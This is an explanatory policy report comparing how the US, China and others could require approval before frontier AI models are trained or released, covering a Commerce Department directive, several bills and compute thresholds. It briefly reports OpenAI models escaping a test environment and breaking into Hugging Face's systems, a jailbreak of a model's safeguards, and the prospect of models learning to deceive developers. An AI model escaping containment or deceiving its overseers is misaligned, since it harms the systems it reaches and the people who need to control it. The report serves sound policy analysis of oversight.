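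The national authority could have stopped a dangerous project before training by refusing a permit, even if the developer never planned to release the model. Private and state-owned developers would both have been under that authority. However, an activity that the drafters failed to list would have needed only a filing. The ethics measures now contain a similar list of three kinds of project, but a project on that list gets a second opinion, usually from a province, whereas the model law would have required a national permit.

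The scholars published a revised version in 2024, but the government has not adopted their scheme. The State Council, China's cabinet, included an AI bill in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then replaced it in 2025 with a vaguer commitment to work on AI legislation. On 31 July 2026 a spokesman for the state planning commission promised to speed up work on an AI law, according to 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心's *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a weekly industry bulletin. In the bulletin's account, he spoke of balancing development and security but mentioned neither permits nor a negative list.

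## What can the US government require before a frontier model is released?

No federal law requires developers to get approval before releasing an AI model in the United States. As of December 2026, the government can ask for early access under a voluntary scheme. In June, it used export controls to cut off access to a model that was already on sale. Some states require developers to publish safety plans, but not to get approval before release. Members of Congress have proposed stricter federal rules, but none has become law.

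### Early access by agreement

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order selects models for government attention by their ability to attack computer systems, not by their training compute. It gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of that ability and a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides whether a model is over the threshold and so counts as a "covered frontier model".

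A developer can ask about a model it is still building. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The government and the developer choose those partners together to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Elsewhere the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as organisations that could use such models for defence. If they can find and repair flaws in their own systems first, a public release is less dangerous.

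The 30 days is a maximum, and it ends when the partners get the model. The order sets no interval between that and the public release. It also covers only cyber abilities, so it would not apply to a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking. Keeping the tests secret means developers can't easily build a model to land just under the threshold, as they could with a published compute limit, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the threshold is sensible.

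The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing these models. This limits what officials can do under that section but does not affect their powers under other laws.

An earlier draft had a 90-day window. In *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the cut to 30 days a minor win for the technology industry but said companies still feared a voluntary system would later become mandatory. Companies may also find it hard to refuse a voluntary request from a government that can pressure them in other ways, and Anthropic came under such pressure ten days later.

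### The Fable 5 directive

On 9 June, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a close relative of its Mythos models, whose hacking abilities had already changed the debate in Washington. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) dates the change to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, and writes that it was clearest among Trump administration officials who had spent months dismissing such risks.

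On 12 June, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. Its other models stayed available.

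The Commerce Department used an "is-informed letter", which lets it tell a particular company that it needs an export licence without first writing a general rule. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's account, describes a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that required a licence before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of the models. The letter also affected foreign staff in Anthropic's own offices, because US export law can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export.

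The letter cited national security authorities but, Anthropic said, gave no specific details of the concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass ("jailbreak") Fable 5's safeguards. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that those safeguards were meant to limit the model's use for some cybersecurity tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities in software. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. A US official confirmed that the directive existed, but the government had not published it when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* appeared. Most of what outsiders know about the government's reasons therefore comes from Anthropic, which disagreed with them.

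An is-informed letter needs no prior hearing, and this one took effect the evening it arrived. Congress has also exempted most export-control decisions from the usual federal rules on hearings and judicial review, so Anthropic had few ways to contest the letter quickly. Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier case in which the US had used export controls this way. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported that Lutnick had stretched laws on transferring sensitive technology to cover the use of a model, and that it was unclear whether the government can dictate who uses one.

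The department later authorised release to specific trusted partners. It ended the directive on 30 June, as Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026) records. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, after the public had been without the model for 19 days.

This was a licence by the test used earlier, because providing the models to foreigners was unlawful until the authority agreed. It was also a call-in, because the case reached the Commerce Department without a written trigger. The executive order offered no finished procedure to use instead, since the voluntary framework was not due until 1 August.

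The directive's main strength was its speed. If the jailbreak was as dangerous as officials apparently believed, waiting weeks for a hearing could have done serious harm. But restricting access by nationality was a poor way to address the danger, because an American criminal can use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign one. The order also took the model away from foreign engineers at Anthropic who might have helped to fix it. A better emergency power would let the government act as quickly but restrict the dangerous use itself.

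### The FRONTIER Act

One bill, the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), contains such a power. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July with four co-sponsors. It sorts developers into tiers by size, and those in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model by the time of release; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
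| Large | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register; report regularly on risks from internal use |
| Very large | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

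The count of operations includes fine-tuning, so a developer can't stay under the limit by splitting training into a main run and several smaller ones. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them. That is a weakness if better methods let smaller runs produce dangerous models, because Congress would have to change the law.

None of these duties requires a developer to get government approval before releasing a model. A developer could publish its report on a new model the same day it releases the model. Registration is closer to notification than to licensing. A large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model without a current statement on file, but the statement covers only names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the bill gives officials no power to reject a complete one.

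The verifier has the more demanding job of assessing whether the developer keeps catastrophic risk low enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. It must consider internal deployment as well as release. It sends its report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot have the official version softened first. The developer then has 14 days to tell the verifier what it will do about any recommendations. However, the bill does not require a favourable report before release. The developer also picks its own verifier, as the French maker of breast implants did, but the department would license verifiers, check their independence and revoke the licences of those that failed.

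Separately, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by helping someone make or release a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

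Before serving a provisional order, the Secretary normally gives the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explains in writing why there is no time. If the Secretary serves the order on 1 March, the developer has until 11 March to request a hearing. If it requests one on the last day, the Secretary must hold the hearing and decide by 10 April. The Secretary must disclose the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supports it. The provisional order lapses by 15 April, so a decision on 10 April would leave the Secretary five days to replace it with a final order. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time.

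By default, an order ends if the Secretary misses the deadlines, which favours the developer. But for up to 45 days no court could review the provisional order, except on a constitutional claim. The Secretary may also have chosen the official who runs the hearing. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The order stays in force during the case unless the court decides otherwise, and the court can overturn it only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful.

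Disobeying an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. This would make it difficult to escape an order by fine-tuning and renaming the model.

Under this procedure, Anthropic would have received a stated basis for the June directive, access to the evidence and a decision within weeks. The bill would also make the procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. But officials who gave another reason, such as espionage, could argue that this rule doesn't apply to them. The June letter contained so little detail that a court might have struggled to tell which kind of reason was behind it.

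Rep. Jay Obernolte's office presents the FRONTIER Act as a risk-based national framework (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, likes that the bill sets one public standard without writing a particular test into law, so that competing verifiers can improve their methods.

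The main objection to the bill is that it would stop states from imposing their own duties on developers over transparency, outside audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk. The bill grew out of a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, and *Congress moves at tech pace* describes it as that draft's "frontier-oversight core". Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but judged that its sweeping limits on state law would make it do more harm than good. That judgment doesn't necessarily apply to the bill, which leaves states free to regulate how people use AI and to protect children. But the trade-off is similar, because states would lose the power to add their own requirements, and the federal law replacing them would not require approval before release.

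LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as H.R. 9925. It shows that the House referred the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, and it lists no later action as of early September.

### Review by the National Security Agency

The American AI Security Act would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models, along with information about their training, safety tests and deployment plans, before releasing them for the first time or deploying substantially changed versions. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The executive order is narrower and covers only cyber abilities. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, announced the bill on 18 September and introduced it on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a Republican.

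The review would last 30 days, and the government could extend it once by another 30. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, deployment would generally depend on the developer carrying out the NSA's recommendations. But if the government did not finish the required process in time, the developer could release the model anyway, the same default rule as in the drug law of 1938.

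*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, criticises this kind of deadline in a different proposal, which would let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre evaluate models but not block them. The institute argued that such a review is only as strong as the evaluator's capacity. The NSA bill is stronger because the agency's recommendations would bind developers, but they would do so only if the agency finished on time. If one team needed the full 60 days for each model, it could complete about six reviews a year. If developers submitted twelve models, half could be released without a finished review, and developers that wanted to avoid review would have the best chance if they submitted when the reviewers were busiest.

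If silence meant refusal instead, an understaffed agency could keep a safe model off the market without having to explain why. A middle course would let releases go ahead by default in most cases, but require the agency to make a decision when early tests had found a dangerous ability.

Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government review. His point about clearances is persuasive for cyber and weapons tests, where the most useful comparison may be with classified knowledge, but the government lacks capacity too. He told New Jersey 101.5 that the bill "isn't about stopping AI or stifling innovation" (*NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*). The House sent the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Intelligence Committee.

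### Asking a judge first

Anthropic has drafted its own bill, under which only the Commerce Department could seek to stop a model. The department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, and could do so only if the expected harm exceeded thresholds written into the law. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the Secretary acts first and a court reviews the decision weeks later.

Requiring the department to go to a judge first protects a developer from an order like the one in June, which arrived without detailed reasons, but a dangerous model may stay available while the lawyers prepare their filings. How much that matters depends on how fast the judge can act and how much evidence the department needs at the start. Judges can issue temporary orders within hours in urgent cases, but a judge with no technical staff may hesitate to switch off a widely used product based only on one department's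 claims.

Senators discussed a similar role for the courts in September. The negotiators included John Thune, the Republican leader; Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that their draft would let the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and send government auditors to test products. The senators were still debating how to involve federal courts if the government wanted to block a release, but companies would be able to challenge such a decision. States would lose the power to enforce their own laws on some of the same risks. Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable", although the strength of the draft's requirements would depend mostly on that definition.

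Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by 29 September, and it was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before the November election. Other senators had their own plans. A July bill text from Sen. Mark Warner's office (2026) would set up an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board under the Commerce Department. In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published principles that included federal testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

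### How the powers compare

The first two rows of the table show what the government has actually used. The others are proposals.

| | Trigger | Who decides | Deadline | If the government is late | How to challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Secret threshold for cyber abilities | The developer, after any government review | Up to 30 days | Developer may release | None needed; the scheme is voluntary |
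| June export directive | Official concern about national security | Commerce Secretary | None | Ban continues | Very limited court review |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency order | Imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce Secretary | 45 days, then 90 at a time | Order lapses | Hearing, then court in Washington |
| American AI Security Act | New or substantially changed covered model | NSA | 30 days, plus 30 | Developer may release | Presumably the federal courts |
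| Anthropic's draft | Harm above set thresholds | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The court's timetable | Model stays available | Developer argues its case before the judge |
| Senate draft | Model the government considers unsafe | Commerce Secretary, with a role for the courts | Not settled | Not settled | Federal court |

Only the American AI Security Act would routinely make a developer wait before release. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would let the developer release a model unless the government intervened, so they depend on somebody noticing the danger in time. Under the FRONTIER Act, that could be the verifier, which must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours of identifying it. The bill's emergency power also covers development and internal use, and the government could use it months before a release.

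Among these proposals, only Anthropic's comes from a company that the law would regulate. Anthropic has an interest in making the government persuade a judge first, because it lost 19 days of sales and service to an order that no judge had seen. That interest is a reason to examine the harm thresholds closely, since they would determine how often the department could go to court. The idea shouldn't be rejected on those grounds, because an arbitrary order could also hurt a startup or a university. Sam Altman's opposition to compulsory approval also serves OpenAI's interests.

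Companies also helped to shape the voluntary rules. In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed an accord with Trump that left room for later regulation. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes it as focused largely on voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers, told AP that oversight is getting harder as models become more powerful. A voluntary promise is weakest when oversight is hard, because a company under competitive pressure can drop it when the checks become expensive.

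Bills that Congress has not passed will expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers. The law firm Crowell & Moring's forecast, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), finds bipartisan support for a mandatory, risk-based framework for frontier developers, but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain under divided government. Cruz said he hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Democratic senator John Hickenlooper wants a special committee on AI and listed strong requirements for outside evaluation among his priorities.

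The President is the larger obstacle. Trump said in September that existing powers were adequate, which suggested he would not sign a bill with new rules for AI companies. If he vetoed one, supporters would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override him. Until a bill becomes law, a federal official who believes a new model is too dangerous to release can either ask the developer to wait or try sending another export-control letter.

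## Which AI systems should need which level of approval?

Rules and bills in the United States and China pick out risky AI systems by their hacking ability, training compute, developers' finances or public availability. The table compares six triggers that an authority for frontier AI could use.

| Trigger | Known before training? | How a developer could evade it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
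| Training compute | Yes, fairly exactly | Stop just below the line, or train on a larger model's answers | Efficient models; extra computation at the time of answering |
| Measured capability | No, only as a forecast | Test lightly or not at all | Abilities nobody tested for |
| Size of the developer | Yes, from its accounts | Spread spending over several companies | Small developers with efficient methods or copied weights |
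| Intended use | Only as the developer describes it | Describe a harmless use | Misuse by others; dangers inside the company |
| Novelty of design | Partly, from the plans | Present a new method as an extension of an old one | A familiar design made much larger |
| Similarity to an approved model | Yes, for planned changes | Make a large change in many small steps | Small changes that remove safeguards |

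### How a compute threshold goes out of date

Most rules start with training compute. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) describes two. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer can calculate a model's training compute from its plans, but the same amount of compute produces a more capable model every year.

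Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the size of this effect. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability, then related a model's place on it to its training compute:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much capability rises with compute, and b measures the quality of the methods. Models of different sizes within one family share a training method, so comparing them gives k, which averaged 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer can therefore reach the same capability a year later with about one-sixth of the compute, because e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) is about six.

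The estimate is rough. It rests on three families of Meta's Llama models, and the full range runs from no gain to a fiftyfold gain each year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an older estimate of about a threefold gain. The table shows what happens to a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Needed after one year | Needed after two years |
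|---|---|---|
| 3× (older estimate) | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 6× (central estimate) | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 20× (Llama 3.1 family alone) | 5 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²³ |

Even at the slowest of these rates, the compute needed for the same capability falls almost to the EU's threshold within two years. Computing power also gets cheaper, by a factor of about 1.3 a year. Combined with the central rate, this means a capability that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $13 million in a year and $1.6 million in two. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that passed 10²⁶ operations and cost at least $100 million in compute, so it would soon have stopped covering new models as capable as the ones its drafters had in mind.

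On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ operations in training, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the figure covers later phases of training as well as the first. A reply to the post notes that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more. If they did, a rule for every company with at least one model over 10²⁶ would still cover Anthropic, but a rule for individual models over that threshold would miss most of the models it released that year.

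Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs had already left one serious incident outside the rules (IT之家, *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*). In that incident, which OpenAI disclosed in July, some of OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models (Mondaq, 2026). Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs for large developers, and McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

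A lower threshold covers many more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that such a threshold would cover between 103 and 306 models by the end of 2028. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training runs, concludes that regulators must either handle many models or raise the threshold over time.

An authority that wants to see only the newest and largest models should raise the threshold as companies build bigger ones. If it wants to see every model that could help someone make a pathogen, it should lower the threshold, because training a model with that ability takes less computing power over time. The FRONTIER Act's thresholds, which officials could only raise, serve the first aim.

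### Abilities that training compute doesn't show

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on a larger one's answers, which gives the small model some of the larger one's skill for a fraction of the compute. Developers can also have a model use more compute when answering, so that it works through a problem at length before it replies. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024 that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. A developer could also run hundreds of such models as a team.

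One response is to count more of the computation. The EU's total includes fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. The physicist Anthony Aguirre goes further in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* (2025) and counts any computation that could have changed the model's output, so a distilled model's total includes the compute of the model it learned from. This closes the gap in principle, but a developer that trained on answers from a competitor's API wouldn't know how much compute to add.

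Ball and Ramakrishnan raise harder cases. Should a failed training run count toward the threshold if the developer restarts from a saved copy? If a developer uses a better design discovered by a covered model to train a new model with little compute, is the new model covered too? Legislators could answer these questions, but US states might answer them differently, and developers could use each answer to work out how to stay just under the threshold.

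In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed pretraining loss as another measure. It measures how well a model predicts text after the first phase of training, with lower loss meaning better predictions. Companies would agree on limits and promise not to go below each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Unlike a count of operations, loss reflects improvements in algorithms. But *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that loss is not affected by the later phase of training, in which developers reward a model for solving problems and writing code.

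According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's index of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the more capable o3 through. Loss is even harder to compare between companies, because they divide text into tokens differently and train on different data, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

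It is still hard to find a better first filter than compute. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, the main reasons are that an inspector can estimate compute before training and verify it afterwards, and that a high threshold spares universities and small companies. Compute is also the only trigger in the table that measures the model objectively and gives an answer before training starts. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using it only to find models that deserve a closer look, and using evaluations to decide what safeguards those models need.

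If the initial review is quick, the compute threshold for it can be low, because reviewing a harmless model takes little effort. But overworked officials may never examine models below the threshold. Although EU law lets the European Commission designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, Caputo expects the compute threshold to matter more in practice than its legal status as a "presumption" suggests, because it gives regulators a clear cutoff.

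### What the model can do

A capability trigger targets the danger directly, but before training it can only be based on forecasts, and the developer has an incentive to predict modest capabilities.

Testing afterwards creates another problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that if finding a dangerous ability brings a model under the rules, its developer has a reason not to look for one. The developer could also test with little effort. The UK's AI Security Institute found that giving AI agents more computation during a test changed their measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks they could solve (*More compute, more capability*). A developer with a small testing budget could therefore honestly report that its model had not shown the dangerous ability.

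An authority could weaken this incentive by choosing the tests and setting a minimum budget for them. It could also send every large model without complete results to the central authority, so that incomplete testing leads to more scrutiny. Neither measure helps with abilities that no test covers, and for those the authority depends on call-in.

### Uses, new designs and near copies

Intended use is a poor basis for setting approval levels for general-purpose models. It also doesn't account for dangers that arise before anyone uses a model, for example if the model learns during training to deceive its developers.

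Use triggers can also cover a wide range of cases. Texas's 2025 bill HB 1709 would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affected people's access to jobs, loans or insurance. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that an employer might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the ad. Such cases would overwhelm a local body. Use triggers work better when the law names a short list of settings, such as control of a power grid.

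Novelty is harder to define, and an applicant can play it down, as Boeing did with MCAS. Instead of asking whether a system is novel, an AI authority could ask whether any approved model has used the same training method, whether the model will keep learning after release, and whether the run is more than five times as large as any the authority has reviewed. These questions would need regular revision, and a developer could give answers that suggest nothing new and still have found something important.

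Similarity, by contrast, keeps a case at the local level. SB 1047 treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new model only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. By the formula for training compute, a developer could train a model with 500 billion weights on nearly 10 trillion more tokens and still call the result a derivative. But someone could remove a model's safeguards with a tiny fraction of that compute.

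A better test would let the local body approve an adaptation if the dangerous-capability tests give the same results as before, the safeguards still work and access is no wider. The local body should compare each version with the last one that had a full review, and add up the compute spent since then. Otherwise ten small changes could produce a very different model that nobody had examined as a whole.

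### Regulating the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base regulation on the developer rather than the model. Their sample trigger covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the past calendar year, or plans to in the current one. US law already regulates many banks and insurers at the company level, because their products change quickly and a failure in the company can suddenly make a safe product dangerous. It regulates drugs individually, because a drug usually doesn't get riskier after it leaves the factory.

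They think AI is more like banking. A company might guard a valuable algorithm badly, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its security. Two of its models might also be dangerous only in combination. For example, one could be a skilled autonomous agent without secret biological knowledge, and the other a much weaker model trained on dangerous biological data. Both could pass separate reviews. A supervisor of the whole company is more likely to notice the combination, and to see models that the company uses internally but never releases.

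They also expect a company trigger to need fewer updates, since the leading companies change more slowly than their models. That is probably right about who leads the field, but other companies may also become able to do harm as the cost of a given capability falls. This undermines a spending threshold just as it undermines a compute threshold. At the rates used above, a project that costs $1 billion today would cost about $16 million in two years, which a company exempt from the rule could easily afford. The rule would also not cover anyone who fine-tunes a powerful model whose weights are public.

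A company's size doesn't show which of its projects need a full review. European banking law offers a model for combining company-based and project-based rules. A bank's size mostly determines who supervises it, but particular decisions, such as granting a licence, have their own procedure. Similarly, a developer's size could determine whether it answers to the central authority, and the features of each project could determine how closely the authority reviews it.

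### A scheme with five tiers

Aguirre's proposal sets controls ranging from none to prohibition, based on how many of three properties a system has. A system is strongly autonomous if it can, or could easily be made to, carry out long tasks in the real world without much human oversight. It is strongly general if it performs many tasks it was not specifically trained to do. It is strongly intelligent if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best. Several tiers call for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptably low.

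| Tier | What puts a system there | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | None of the properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | One property | Nothing | Depends on risk and use; possibly an approved safety case |
| RT-2 | Two properties | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | All three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Stricter safety case, with proof of control and a permanent off switch |
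| RT-4 | More than 10²⁷ operations in training, or 10²⁰ a second in use | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Aguirre classifies GPT-4 as general but neither autonomous nor expert, which would put it in RT-1. The insurer's adapted model would probably be in RT-1 too. A frontier model that works unattended as an agent and matches experts across many fields has all three properties, so its developer would need approval before training.

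The scheme counts a model's properties as if they were all equally worrying, but a narrow skill in a dangerous subject may be the worst of them. A specialised model that was superb at designing pathogens, but could do nothing else and took no actions of its own, would have only one property, so it would fall in RT-1 and face no requirement before training. A short list of dangerous subjects, like NIH's separate rule for potent toxins, would fix this.

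The other difficulty is that RT-2 and RT-3 impose duties before training that depend on what the model will be able to do afterwards. Aguirre's sample plan for introducing the limits partly avoids this problem by requiring developers to register every run above 10²⁵ operations, whatever capabilities they expect the model to have.

### When the top tier is a ban

RT-4's training limit is 10²⁷ operations, which a cluster of computers working at 10²⁰ operations a second would reach in about 116 days. Such a cluster would need 250,000 of the chips in the earlier example. The ban would last until countries agreed to lift it. Because algorithms improve, Aguirre would let an international agency lower the limit, and it would have to do so often. If algorithms became six times more efficient each year, a limit of 10²⁷ would in two years permit a model that takes 3.6 × 10²⁸ operations to train today.

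Two bills from 2026 define the AI systems they would ban by what those systems could do. In September the British MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI. It would ban developing, deploying or operating any AI system that can seriously damage the country's security because it can neutralise or get around the human authorities responsible. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Artificial Superintelligence Ban Act. According to Mondaq, it would also halt AI development more generally until the country had safety regulations.

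The British definition describes the danger much better than a number does, but nobody can apply it to a training run in advance, and testing a finished system against it could itself be the event the ban is meant to prevent. The bill therefore adds controls on "precursors", the resources and inputs that could contribute to such a system. Most of the practical effect would depend on how officials defined precursors, and compute would be an obvious candidate. A ban on a capability therefore still needs a measurable trigger, which has the same problem of becoming outdated.

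Neither ban looks close to becoming law. Sobel's is a private member's bill, and the British government has publicly rejected a milder proposal for emergency powers to shut down AI systems.

### Combining the triggers

Legislators can require all triggers to be met or just one, and this choice matters more than the exact numbers. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would cover a model only if it used more than 10²⁵ training operations and its developer had more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly research spending. The framework adds that a capability threshold may make sense later. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, notes that US bills often combine compute with cost or revenue in this way, whereas the EU sets a lower compute threshold and can also designate smaller models. In the EU, then, a model can be covered by either route.

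*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes scoring each model by multiplying its training compute, autonomy and reach, with autonomy and reach each measured from 0 to 1. A model trained with 10²⁶ operations that is half as autonomous as the leading system and has a tenth of the reach of the most widely used one scores 5 × 10²⁴. Safeguards increase with the score, so a developer gains little by staying just below a threshold. Multiplication alone would give a powerful model in a sealed laboratory a score near zero, even though its developer could quickly connect it to the internet. Mehta therefore sets a minimum value for reach and recalculates the score whenever access changes.

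False alarms are the price of a wider net. Suppose that a compute test flags 60% of dangerous projects and 5% of safe ones, a capability test flags 70% and 8%, and a novelty test flags 40% and 10%. If the tests err independently, they would sort 100 applications, 5 of them dangerous, as follows:

| Rule for sending a case up | Dangerous projects flagged, out of 5 | Safe projects flagged, out of 95 |
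|---|---|---|
| Compute test alone | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Any one of the tests | 4.6 | 20.3 |
| At least two of the tests | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| All of the tests | 0.8 | Almost none |

Flagging only projects that meet two tests catches as many dangerous projects as using compute alone, with a third as many false alarms. Flagging projects that meet any one test catches over 90% of the dangerous ones, but it also flags more than four times as many safe projects as compute alone. In practice the tests would overlap because large models tend to be capable, so the "any one" rule would catch fewer dangerous projects than the table shows.

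The earlier example put review and delay at $500,000, with a 10% chance that the central authority refuses a safe project worth $10 million, so each false alarm costs about $1.5 million on average. Switching from the compute-only rule to the "any one" rule adds about 15.5 false alarms, which cost about $23 million in total. It also flags 1.6 additional dangerous projects, at roughly $14 million each. That is a low price for flagging a project that could help start an epidemic, but a waste of money if the worst outcome is a batch of misleading insurance letters.

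The rule could vary with the stakes. A project run by a large developer, or by anyone working in a listed dangerous subject, could go to the central authority if it met any one test. Other projects could go there if they met two, and the local body could also refer any case that worried it.

Some signals are too noisy to justify a decision on their own. Ho and colleagues built a detector for sudden accelerations in AI progress and tested it on simulated data. It usually detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it also raised an alarm in 38% of simulations in which nothing had changed. They recommend using it to start an investigation. An authority could respond to such an alarm by rechecking its thresholds, without delaying any applications.

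## At which points between planning and release should approval be required?

Requiring approval before training is early enough to guard against theft and unapproved internal use, while requiring it at release lets the authority test a finished model. Two proposals for the United States spread approvals over a project in different ways.

### Certifying a model like an aircraft

*Certified Safe* adapts the FAA's procedure for approving new aircraft types. A developer must pass four gates before release and has continuing duties afterwards.

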